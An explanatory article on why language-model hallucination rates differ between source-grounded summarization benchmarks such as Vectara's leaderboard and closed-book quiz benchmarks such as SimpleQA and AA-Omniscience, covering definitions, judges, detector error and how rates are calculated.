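# Why hallucination rates differ between source-grounded and closed-book tests of language models

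## The two settings and what "hallucination" means in each

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. Training also stores a good deal of factual information in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge. Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the text they were given. Published hallucination rates come mostly from two kinds of test. In a grounded test, the model gets a source text and has to answer from it alone. In a closed-book test, it gets only a question, with no documents, search or other tools.

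The same model can have very different hallucination rates in the two settings. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 1.4% in August 2025 on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, where models summarize short documents. (Vectara sells software for retrieval and for detecting hallucinations.) At the same setting, GPT-5 had a rate of 82.1% in March 2026 on *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 hard closed-book questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. At minimal reasoning, the rates were 4.9% and 86.2%. These rates are for particular editions of each test. Vectara has since introduced longer and harder articles, on which GPT-5's rate exceeds 10%, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy.

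Much of the confusion about hallucination rates comes from differences in the reference, which is what a judge (a person or model) checks an answer against to decide whether it counts as a hallucination. Vectara's reference is the document the model was given, while Artificial Analysis' reference is a stored correct answer that the model never sees. Vectara therefore measures faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports a statement, even if the statement is false, while Artificial Analysis measures factuality, meaning whether a statement is true regardless of what any source says.

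### From nothing supplied to everything supplied

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* Most earlier work had either given the model a passage containing the answer, a task known as reading comprehension, or let the system search a collection of texts for it. Roberts and colleagues compared searching to an open-book exam and their own set-up to a closed-book exam, where the student has to memorize everything beforehand. They further trained T5, a Google language model, in sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, on three sets of questions without the accompanying documents. Its best version scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, just ahead of the best retrieval system they listed (42.4), and 35.2 on Natural Questions, where the best retrieval system scored 41.5.

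Current models with web search fall between the two settings, since they start with only the question but can look for sources. They have to decide when to search, choose the query and read the right page, and they need some parametric knowledge to do that well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", where a model that does not recognize the abbreviation for Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

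In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages for the question and places them in the prompt before the model answers, so the model doesn't decide whether to search. The passages may not be useful. If they contain enough information to answer the question, they are called sufficient context. Reading comprehension tests always provide sufficient context. Summarization relies most heavily on the source, since the supplied document defines the whole task.

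*NanoKnow* (2026) tested the same models at different points on part of this scale. It put questions to nanochat, a family of language models, first closed-book and then with a passage from nanochat's own training data that contained the answer. Although the models had already trained on the passage, accuracy still jumped at every model size, with smaller relative gains for larger models. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about supplied paragraphs, the original paragraph helped more than the training passage did. The paper likens the training passage to a textbook and the original paragraph to the answer booklet.

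Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant passages still frequently add unsupported information or contradict those passages.

### How one word acquired several references

Two groups at Google wrote about hallucination within a few months of each other in 2020 and meant different things by it. Roberts and colleagues ended their paper by complaining that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Their setting has no source document, so a hallucination can only be a made-up answer. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that compress a news article into a single sentence. They say a summary contains a hallucination if the article doesn't support some span of it, even if that span is true. Paraphrases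 and anything a reader can infer from the article count as supported.

Three annotators judged each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, drawn from 500 BBC articles that each had one summary by a journalist and four by machines. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. The annotators also sorted the unsupported spans into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the document. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A machine summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", joining a person and an office that the article mentions separately. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the document, as when another system called the Conservative candidate Nigel Goldsmith.

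The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination have since been reworded. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the document, and an extrinsic one as a span that cannot be verified from the document alone. The two versions usually classify an error the same way, but they may differ on the Khan example. According to Maynez and colleagues, the article merely fails to confirm that he had been mayor, so the error becomes extrinsic on a strict reading of the 2022 wording. Anyone comparing intrinsic rates across papers should check which version each paper used.

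Maynez and colleagues also used the term "factual hallucination" for information that is true but missing from the document. The London article never gives the year of the election, but one of the machine summaries and the BBC journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable if they made for a better summary, but acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that true additions could improve a summary, and notes that little work had been done on measuring them.

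Vectara settled the matter in the prompt for its newer leaderboard, which reads in part: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Under that prompt, writing "2016" is as much a failure to follow instructions as a failure of accuracy. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model's score on grounded tests depends partly on how well it can restrict itself to the text when told to, so the tests may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate.

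Outside summarization, researchers often define hallucination by whether the output is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for confident answers that aren't true, with no mention of a source. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues, uses a different definition. As Fan and colleagues describe it, output is compared with the model's input or its training data, and truth isn't part of the definition in either setting. Under this definition, a model that repeats a mistake common in its training text is not hallucinating, even though it is wrong.

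This is clear in principle but hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Vectara gives the same reason for not testing models on arbitrary questions. HalluLens works around the problem by building tasks from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models trained on it. Fan and colleagues reply that a model may have learned its answer from another source, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article does not establish a conflict with the training data.

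Their own definition keeps the same idea but changes how it is checked. An output is a hallucination if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its prompt support it. Irrelevant search results, stale training data and bad arithmetic count as other kinds of failure. To make this testable, they instruct models to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looks for the source and reads it. A claim fails if the source does not exist, or if the source exists but does not support the claim, which is then called misgrounded. Their example is a claim that SimpleQA, a real benchmark of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its creators wanted answers that would not change over time.

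Unlike most, the definition specifies the reference for judging outputs. In practice, though, the cited page is only a rough proxy for what the model has stored. A model could store a fact correctly, attach the wrong citation and still fail.

### One article, four sentences

The London article shows how faithfulness and factuality can differ. Three of the sentences in the table draw on the article or its summaries. The other is based on a hypothetical misprint in the article that turned the 9,227 votes cast in the Conservative primary into 92,270. The closed-book verdicts are for the case where the model gave each sentence as its answer to a question, with nothing to read.

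| | The article supports it | The article does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." Grounded: faithful. Closed-book: correct. | "The election is in 2016." Grounded: hallucination. Closed-book: correct. |
| False | "The primary drew 92,270 votes." Grounded: faithful. Closed-book: incorrect. | "Sadiq Khan is a former mayor of London." Grounded: hallucination. Closed-book: incorrect. |

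A grounded judge checks only whether the source supports a claim, while a closed-book judge checks only whether the claim is true. If a summary adds a correct election year that the source doesn't give, the grounded judge counts it as a hallucination, but a closed-book judge would accept the same year as a quiz answer. If the source contains a misprint, a summary can repeat it and still be faithful, but a closed-book judge would mark it wrong.

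The rows are less reliable than they look, because a closed-book judge compares the answer with a stored one rather than with the facts. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that 57 were not clear errors. Twenty differed from the stored answer only in phrasing, 20 were acceptable answers missing from the list, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. For "where does the us launch space shuttles from", the stored answer was "florida", so T5 was marked wrong for naming a launch pad at Kennedy Space Center.

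Whether true but unsupported additions count as hallucinations made little difference for the summarizers of 2020. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, meaning additions the source does not support, were false. The models with general pretraining had the largest share of true additions. Today's models store far more facts, so that share has probably grown, at least where the prompt does not forbid outside knowledge.

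These differences alone cannot explain the gap between GPT-5's two rates. Counting true additions as hallucinations raises the grounded rate, yet GPT-5's grounded rate is the lower of the two. Errors copied from the source lower the grounded rate because they don't count as hallucinations, but the documents would have to be full of mistakes for this to account for a gap of 80 points.

### What each rate estimates

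The two rates also have different denominators, which is easiest to see if one writes each as a conditional probability. For Vectara's leaderboard:

$$R_{\text{grounded}} = P(\text{summary has unsupported content} \mid \text{model summarized the document})$$

In words: of the summaries that the model actually wrote, what share contain something that the document does not support, in the judge's opinion? For AA-Omniscience, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

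$$R_{\text{closed-book}} = P(\text{answer is incorrect} \mid \text{answer is not fully correct}) = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions, replies in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. In words: of the questions that the model failed to get right, on what share did it give a wrong answer, when it could have abstained?

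The grounded formula does not measure whether the model's claims are true. The closed-book formula uses no source document and ignores every question the model got right, so a model that answers 99 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrong on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%. GPT-5 got about 41% of the questions right, so its 82% hallucination rate applies to the other 59%, and it answered roughly 49% of all the questions incorrectly.

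Declining to answer also affects the two rates differently. Vectara excludes refusals to summarize from its count, while the closed-book rate keeps abstentions in its denominator, which lowers it. A closed-book rate can therefore be low. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a rate of 4% on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

Vectara has defended its summarization hallucination rate as a good analogue for how truthful models are overall. Some pairs of models that appear on both its leaderboard and Artificial Analysis' closed-book leaderboard of March 2026 are evidence against this. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates on Vectara's leaderboard, 0.7%, while Claude 4 Sonnet had 4.5%. On the closed-book test, Gemini's rate was 86.5% and Claude's, without extended reasoning, was 40.8%. The closed-book rate's unusual denominator doesn't explain the reversal, because Gemini also gave more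 wrong answers as a share of all questions, about 66% compared with Claude's 32%.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the two settings draw on different abilities. The researchers trained models on anonymized text so that they would store as few facts as possible. For a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy fell from 40.3% to 3.8% on LAMA, a test of stored facts, and from 39.7% to 1.9% on SQuAD questions without their paragraphs. Despite losing nearly everything a closed-book test measures, the knowledgeless models were better calibrated than ordinarily trained ones when given a passage. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.091, against 0.128 for ordinary training. This does not show that such models would summarize more faithfully, because calibration is not a hallucination rate.

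## How a grounded summarization rate is produced

Vectara has used the same basic procedure for its leaderboard since 2023. It gives a model an article and asks for a summary, then uses its own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) to estimate whether the article supports the summary. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that fail this check.

### From an article to a percentage

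Vectara originally told the model to stick to the passage and summarize its core information. For the new version of the leaderboard, launched in November 2025, Vectara uses a stricter prompt. It forbids inference and internal knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, and tells the model to keep the article's tone. The prompt also includes a fixed sentence for the model to output if the text is unreadable, irrelevant or too thin to summarize.

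HHEM then compares the summary with the article and scores how well the article supports it, from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. HHEM is a classifier, a model trained for one sorting task, rather than a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* defends this choice, arguing that language-model judges are slow and expensive, and that using one to grade a similar model risks an "echo chamber" effect.

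The cut-off makes each summary's result all-or-nothing. A summary that scores 0.49 counts as one hallucination, whether it has a single wrong date or five invented events, and a summary that scores 0.51 counts as none. The final percentage therefore doesn't show how many errors the bad summaries contain or how serious they are.

Vectara's original and new leaderboards handle refusals differently. For the original, Vectara sent 1,000 short documents to every model, but some models' content filters rejected some of them. It calculated the rates on the 831 documents that every model had summarized, so all the rates covered the same texts. On the new leaderboard, each model's rate covers only the articles it summarized. Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so it also publishes an answer rate, the percentage of articles the model summarized. Its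 launch chart of the best 25 models left out any with an answer rate under 95%.

Even a 5% refusal rate could matter when the hallucination rates are this small. Suppose a model summarizes 95% of the articles and HHEM flags 3% of those summaries. If the model would have hallucinated on every article it refused, its rate on the full set would be 7.9%. That is the worst case, and nothing suggests real models come close to it, but it shows why the hallucination rate should be read together with the share of articles summarized.

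### Why the rates can be so low

Everything the model needs is in the prompt, so it only has to choose what to mention and reword it. It can leave out a confusing paragraph without being penalized, because HHEM checks only what the summary contains. A closed-book question asks for one particular fact, so the model doesn't have this choice.

A model can therefore score well by paraphrasing cautiously. In the extreme case, Tamber and colleagues point out, a program that copies parts of the article word for word would technically avoid hallucinations. The new prompt's length limit stops a model from copying the whole article, but not from copying a few of its sentences.

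The original documents made the task easier still, because many were so short that they contained little for a model to confuse. They came from sources such as CNN, the Daily Mail, the BBC and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues report a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer.

By August 2025, the lowest rate on Vectara's original leaderboard was 0.6%, for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, and GPT-4.1's was 2.0%. Qwen3-0.6B, with only 600 million parameters, had a rate of 3.7%, slightly lower than the 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's flagship. A model that small cannot store nearly as many facts as a flagship model, so its result fits the idea that summarizing short news stories takes very little parametric knowledge. However, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older model of about the same size from the same developer, had a rate of 25.2%, so small models do not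 automatically get low rates.

### What happened with longer and harder articles

By late 2025, so many models had clustered near the top of the original leaderboard that Vectara replaced the dataset. The new one has over 7,700 articles on law, medicine, finance, technology and other fields, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words). Vectara classed 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. Its example of a low-complexity text is a first-person news article about panic attacks. Its high-complexity example is a page from an electronics manual about how a chip starts up. Different groups of pins control different settings, so a summary could attach a setting to the wrong group.

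Most of the models that Vectara named at the launch had much higher rates than before.

| Model | Original leaderboard, August 2025 | New leaderboard, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | over 10% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeded 10% on the new leaderboard, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had a rate of 4.5% on the original one. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released just before the new leaderboard launched, had a rate of 13.6%. But the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, barely changed, and it ranked first.

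Vectara changed the articles and the prompt at the same time, so the table cannot show how much each contributed to the rise. Its breakdowns of the new results are better evidence of the articles' effect, because they hold the prompt and detector fixed. Models consistently had higher rates on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. When Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length, rates generally rose with length. It reported the two effects separately, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to complexity, or the reverse.

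Part of the effect of length may be simple arithmetic. A longer article allows a longer summary, and a longer summary has more chances to fail. If a summary makes $n$ claims, and each has the same independent probability $p$ of being unsupported, then

$$P(\text{at least one unsupported claim}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each summary makes ten claims and each claim has a 0.14% chance of being wrong, about 1.4% of summaries would contain an error, which matches GPT-5's rate on the original leaderboard. With 50 claims and the same accuracy per claim, 6.8% would. The claim counts are illustrative, and real errors tend to cluster in the same response, which weakens the effect. Still, a model's rate could rise several times over because its summaries contain more claims, even if it is no less accurate on each one.

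### Do reasoning models hallucinate more in summaries?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara noted that many of the best known, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates above 10% on the new leaderboard, but it did not test why. One hypothesis is that a model that reasons about an article tends to draw conclusions from it, which the prompt forbids even when they are sensible. Another is that reasoning models write longer summaries, which have more room for error.

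The original leaderboard gives only mixed support to either idea. Vectara tested several models at more than one reasoning setting, and more reasoning usually went with a lower rate or made no difference. GPT-5 had a much lower rate at high reasoning than at minimal. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini was 6.8% at its low setting and 5.1% at its high one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 4.4% without extended reasoning and 4.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 fits the new leaderboard's pattern better, with a rate of 14.3% compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model DeepSeek built it from.

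DeepSeek-R1's summaries averaged 77 words and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 88, so length doesn't explain R1's result. Length might help explain the 16.1% rate of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, because its summaries averaged about 200 words. Reasoning may do more harm on long, technical articles than on short news stories, but comparing different companies' models cannot establish that. A better test would run one model at several reasoning settings on the new articles.

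### How often the detector is wrong

All of these rates depend on HHEM, which makes mistakes. Tamber and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Vectara, compared HHEM and other detectors with human labels on four datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of clean summaries that it passes. Random guessing would give 50%.

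The open version of HHEM averaged 65.8% when judging whole summaries and did best, at 76.6%, on summaries by systems from before ChatGPT. The best detector overall was GPT-4o, which averaged 77.4% with the most effective prompt tested. The open version of HHEM did reasonably well for its size, since it has only 110 million parameters and was the smallest detector in the comparison. Its accuracy may not apply to the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues say that the original leaderboard used the open version, but according to Vectara's documentation it used the commercial one.

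HHEM did worst on FaithBench, where it scored 52.6%. The dataset has 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, with summaries by ten models. It is deliberately hard, because it uses the articles whose summaries caused the most disagreement among several detectors, including HHEM. This selection probably makes HHEM look worse than it would on ordinary articles.

Human annotators then labelled the problems in each summary as "Unwanted" (contradictory or unsupported information), "Benign" (information not in the article but supported by general knowledge) or "Questionable" (unclear cases). By the majority verdicts Tamber and colleagues used, 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) had unwanted hallucinations, and only 203 (27%) were clean. Judging from HHEM's two published accuracy scores on this set, it caught only about 8% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed about 97% of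 the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy rose to 66.7% when the researchers first split each summary into separate claims.

A little algebra shows what such mistakes do to a published rate. Let $h$ be the true share of summaries with hallucinations, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $c$ the share of clean summaries that it passes. The reported rate is

$$r = s\,h + (1-c)(1-h)$$

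The first term counts real hallucinations and the second counts false alarms. The reported rate can't be smaller than the second term, so Finix-S1-32B's 0.6% means that HHEM gave almost no false alarms on that model's summaries. The reported rate puts no similar limit on misses. If HHEM caught only half of the bad summaries on the original leaderboard and gave no false alarms, GPT-4.1's true rate would be 4.0% instead of 2.0%. FaithBench's 8% would imply a far larger correction, but it shouldn't be applied to the whole leaderboard because it comes from articles chosen to make detectors fail. The low rates on the original leaderboard are probably underestimates, by an unknown amount.

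### A judge that sees human annotations

Tamber and colleagues also built a more accurate judge, called FaithJudge. It prompts a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning) to evaluate a summary. The prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, with human annotations of their hallucinations, as examples of the mistakes that article tends to cause. On FaithBench, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 84%. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones.

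The new judge, FaithJudge, also ranked the models more like human annotators did. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, Vectara's original leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from FaithBench's human annotations, while FaithJudge reversed six. But FaithJudge works only on articles that people have already annotated, so it can't score Vectara's 7,700 new ones unless people annotate them first.

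The rates still depend heavily on which language model does the judging. In one experiment, three models used the FaithJudge method to judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini itself counted 31 hallucinated responses (6%), o3-mini counted 52 (10%) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick counted 71 (14%). For o3-mini's own responses, the rate ranged from 6% to 18%. The rankings varied much less than the rates, since all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last and disagreed only about the order of the other two.

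Human labels are also imperfect. FaithBench reports that its annotators sometimes disagreed, especially over benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues noticed that some labels were wrong.

### Rates on other grounded tasks

Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries they studied contained hallucinations. Current models are much better at the task, but their grounded rates can still be high on hard articles or other kinds of source material.

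To cover more tasks, Tamber and colleagues combined FaithBench with material from RAGTruth, another collection of responses with human labels. The RAGTruth tasks include summarizing articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and writing an overview of a business from structured data, such as its opening hours and features. They dropped any RAGTruth source on which none of the original models had hallucinated, so this sample is also harder than average. The table compares FaithJudge's results for five models with their rates on Vectara's original leaderboard. FaithJudge counts invalid responses as hallucinations.

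| Model | Vectara's original leaderboard | FaithBench articles | RAGTruth articles | Questions about passages | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 29% | 7% | 1% | 13% |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 35% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 39% | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% |

Every cell in the table is a grounded rate, and GPT-4o's rates range from 1.5% to 40%. The first two columns use the same type of task, since FaithBench takes its articles from Vectara's original leaderboard. Their rates differ because FaithBench selected hard articles and used a different judge. The rates in the last column depend much more on the task. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, hallucinated in about half of its business overviews but in 12% of its answers to questions about passages.

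GPT-4o's 40% shows that errors can be common even when the source is in the prompt, but it is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate for news summaries. Outside Vectara's leaderboard, the lowest rates in the table are for questions about passages, where the answer is often short and the question specifies what information to find.

### Asking chatbots about a pile of documents

People often use document tools for looser tasks than summarizing a single article. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three products on work a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The products were ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents with citations. The researchers asked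 each of them five questions, which ranged from the main arguments for a ban to particular testimony in named court cases. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

One of the researchers read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). These were four of ChatGPT's ten responses (40%), six of Gemini's 15 (40%) and two of NotebookLM's 15 (13%).

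The ChatGPT result differs sharply from GPT-5's result on Vectara's leaderboard. The researchers used ChatGPT in August 2025, when it ran on GPT-5, and GPT-5 at high reasoning had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on the leaderboard that month. Both tests gave source documents to a model from the same family, but they differed in most other ways. ChatGPT had to find the relevant passages among dozens of documents, the questions invited interpretation, and a person, rather than HHEM, checked the answers.

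The kinds of error were different too. The tools often added unsupported claims about the documents themselves, such as that an article was for a general audience, but rarely invented people or numbers. They also presented attributed opinions as facts, such as a senator's view at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok. About 14% of the hallucinations were more serious. In one, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited.

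The errors also clustered. Gemini's six faulty responses had four hallucinations each on average, and NotebookLM's two had three each. Such clustering would make the rate per response rise more slowly with length than in the calculation for independent errors.

Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did better because it grounds its answers in explicit citations, which is plausible, but the sample is too small to show it. With only 15 responses per tool, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 4% to 38% for NotebookLM and about 20% to 64% for Gemini. The products also differ in their underlying models and in how they search the documents, and only one person judged the responses. The researchers call the findings directional, and the study is better evidence about the types of mistakes than about their frequency.

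### Is the test measuring obedience?

Fan and colleagues object that grounded tests partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to stick to the text. This objection applies especially to Vectara's new prompt. If most flagged summaries only added true details, the leaderboard would mainly measure how well models follow that instruction.

FaithBench gives a rough idea of how common such cases are. Of the 547 summaries with some kind of hallucination, the annotators' majority verdict was "Benign" for 84 (about 15%), questionable for 67, and unwanted for 396. Harmless general knowledge therefore accounts for a small part of the problem in this sample. The share could differ under the stricter new prompt, which also rules out reasonable inferences.

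The other reply is that a document tool is supposed to restrict itself to the source. Vectara makes a version of this argument when it says that models in retrieval-augmented generation summarize search results. If a reporter asks what is in a court filing and the tool mixes in a fact from its training data, the reporter may attribute that fact to the filing. That mistake is just as serious when the fact is true, so being accurate in this use includes following the instruction to stay within the source.

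## How a closed-book rate is produced

In a closed-book test, the question writers decide which facts the model has to recall, so the hallucination rate depends on their choices as well as on the model. It also depends on how they count questions the model declines to answer.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

OpenAI's SimpleQA is probably the best-known closed-book test. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question had to be short and have a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For each question, the trainer looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer then answered the remaining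 questions independently, and the researchers dropped any on which the two trainers disagreed.

This rule raises the hallucination rate without any change in the model. If a model has a probability $q$ of answering a question incorrectly, and the four answers are independent, the question survives with probability

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1-(1-q)^4$$

As an invented example, suppose the trainers write 800 easy questions, which models get wrong 5% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which models get wrong 70% of the time. A model would be wrong on 18% of the full set. If the test keeps only questions that at least one of four models gets wrong, about 148 easy and 198 hard questions remain, and the same model would be wrong on 42% of them. Four closely related models would make the same mistakes more often than this assumes, but the filter would still raise the error rate.

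The rule also favours questions that lead models to guess. The trainers needed at least one wrong answer, and an abstention did not count as one, so they had to discard any question that all four models declined to answer, however obscure the fact was.

Wei and colleagues checked whether their questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models generally.

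Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer in its closed-book test, FACTS Parametric. The test includes only questions that many users had shown interest in and that were still challenging for models. A high error rate on such a test mostly means that the model failed to recall facts it had probably seen, which is common when a fact appears rarely in training text.

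AA-Omniscience tests specialist knowledge instead. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. The agent also repaired or removed bad questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

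OpenAI has published much less about PersonQA, its test of facts about people. The company's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, describes the test as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, but gives no rule for choosing the people or the facts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how hard the questions are. According to the card, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA and 51% on SimpleQA, while o4-mini had rates of 48% and 79%. Neither model had web access or a source text in either test, so the same model's rate can differ by 18 or even 31 points between two closed-book tests from the same developer.

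### What the judge marks as wrong

In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model compares each reply with the stored answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the stored answer is incorrect, even if it is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that names both him and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect. A reply that tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two.

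AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. If a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the stored answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The prompt also tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that doesn't follow this instruction gets a higher hallucination rate, so the test partly measures instruction following, as Vectara's summarization test does when it requires models to stick to the article.

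The stored answers are sometimes wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and examined the 56 answers that the grader marked incorrect. The grader was wrong about 15 of them and the trainer had made a mistake on 13, which left 28 questions with real problems. They therefore estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA questions are flawed. For one of the 28, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

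A 3% error rate in the stored answers hardly matters when GPT-4o is wrong on 61% of the questions, but it matters more as models improve. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), by researchers at Google, cites incorrect stored answers as one reason for a new edition. The researchers filtered and corrected the original questions to produce a set of 1,000 that models must answer without tools.

### Choosing the denominator

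Once the judge has graded the replies, researchers can divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, of questions the model attempted, or of questions it did not get right. The table shows all three rates for SimpleQA results from 2024. Wei and colleagues published the first three columns, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
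|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79% | 21% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, has the lowest rate in two of these columns and the highest in the other. It abstained on three-quarters of the questions, so it gave few wrong answers overall, but most of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o's rate ranges from 61% to 98% because it almost never abstained. *HalluLens* (2025) cites the SimpleQA results as evidence that models often give a wrong answer when they should abstain, but the table shows that models already differed widely in how often they did this in 2024.

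OpenAI's PersonQA rates appear to use all questions as the denominator. For o3, the accuracy was 59% and the hallucination rate 33%, which leaves 8% of questions. For the older o1, they were 47% and 16%, which leaves 37%. If the models abstained on all the remaining questions, o1 was wrong on about 25% of the questions it attempted and o3 on about 36%. So o1's hallucination rate was about half of o3's partly because it answered fewer questions and partly because its answers were more reliable. OpenAI attributed the difference to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and incorrect.

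Artificial Analysis calculates the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model failed to get right, but readers easily mistake it for a share of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this mistake when it defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under its definition, right and wrong answers would add up to an impossible 142% of the questions. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that Gemini failed to get right, so the model was wrong on about 40% of the whole set.

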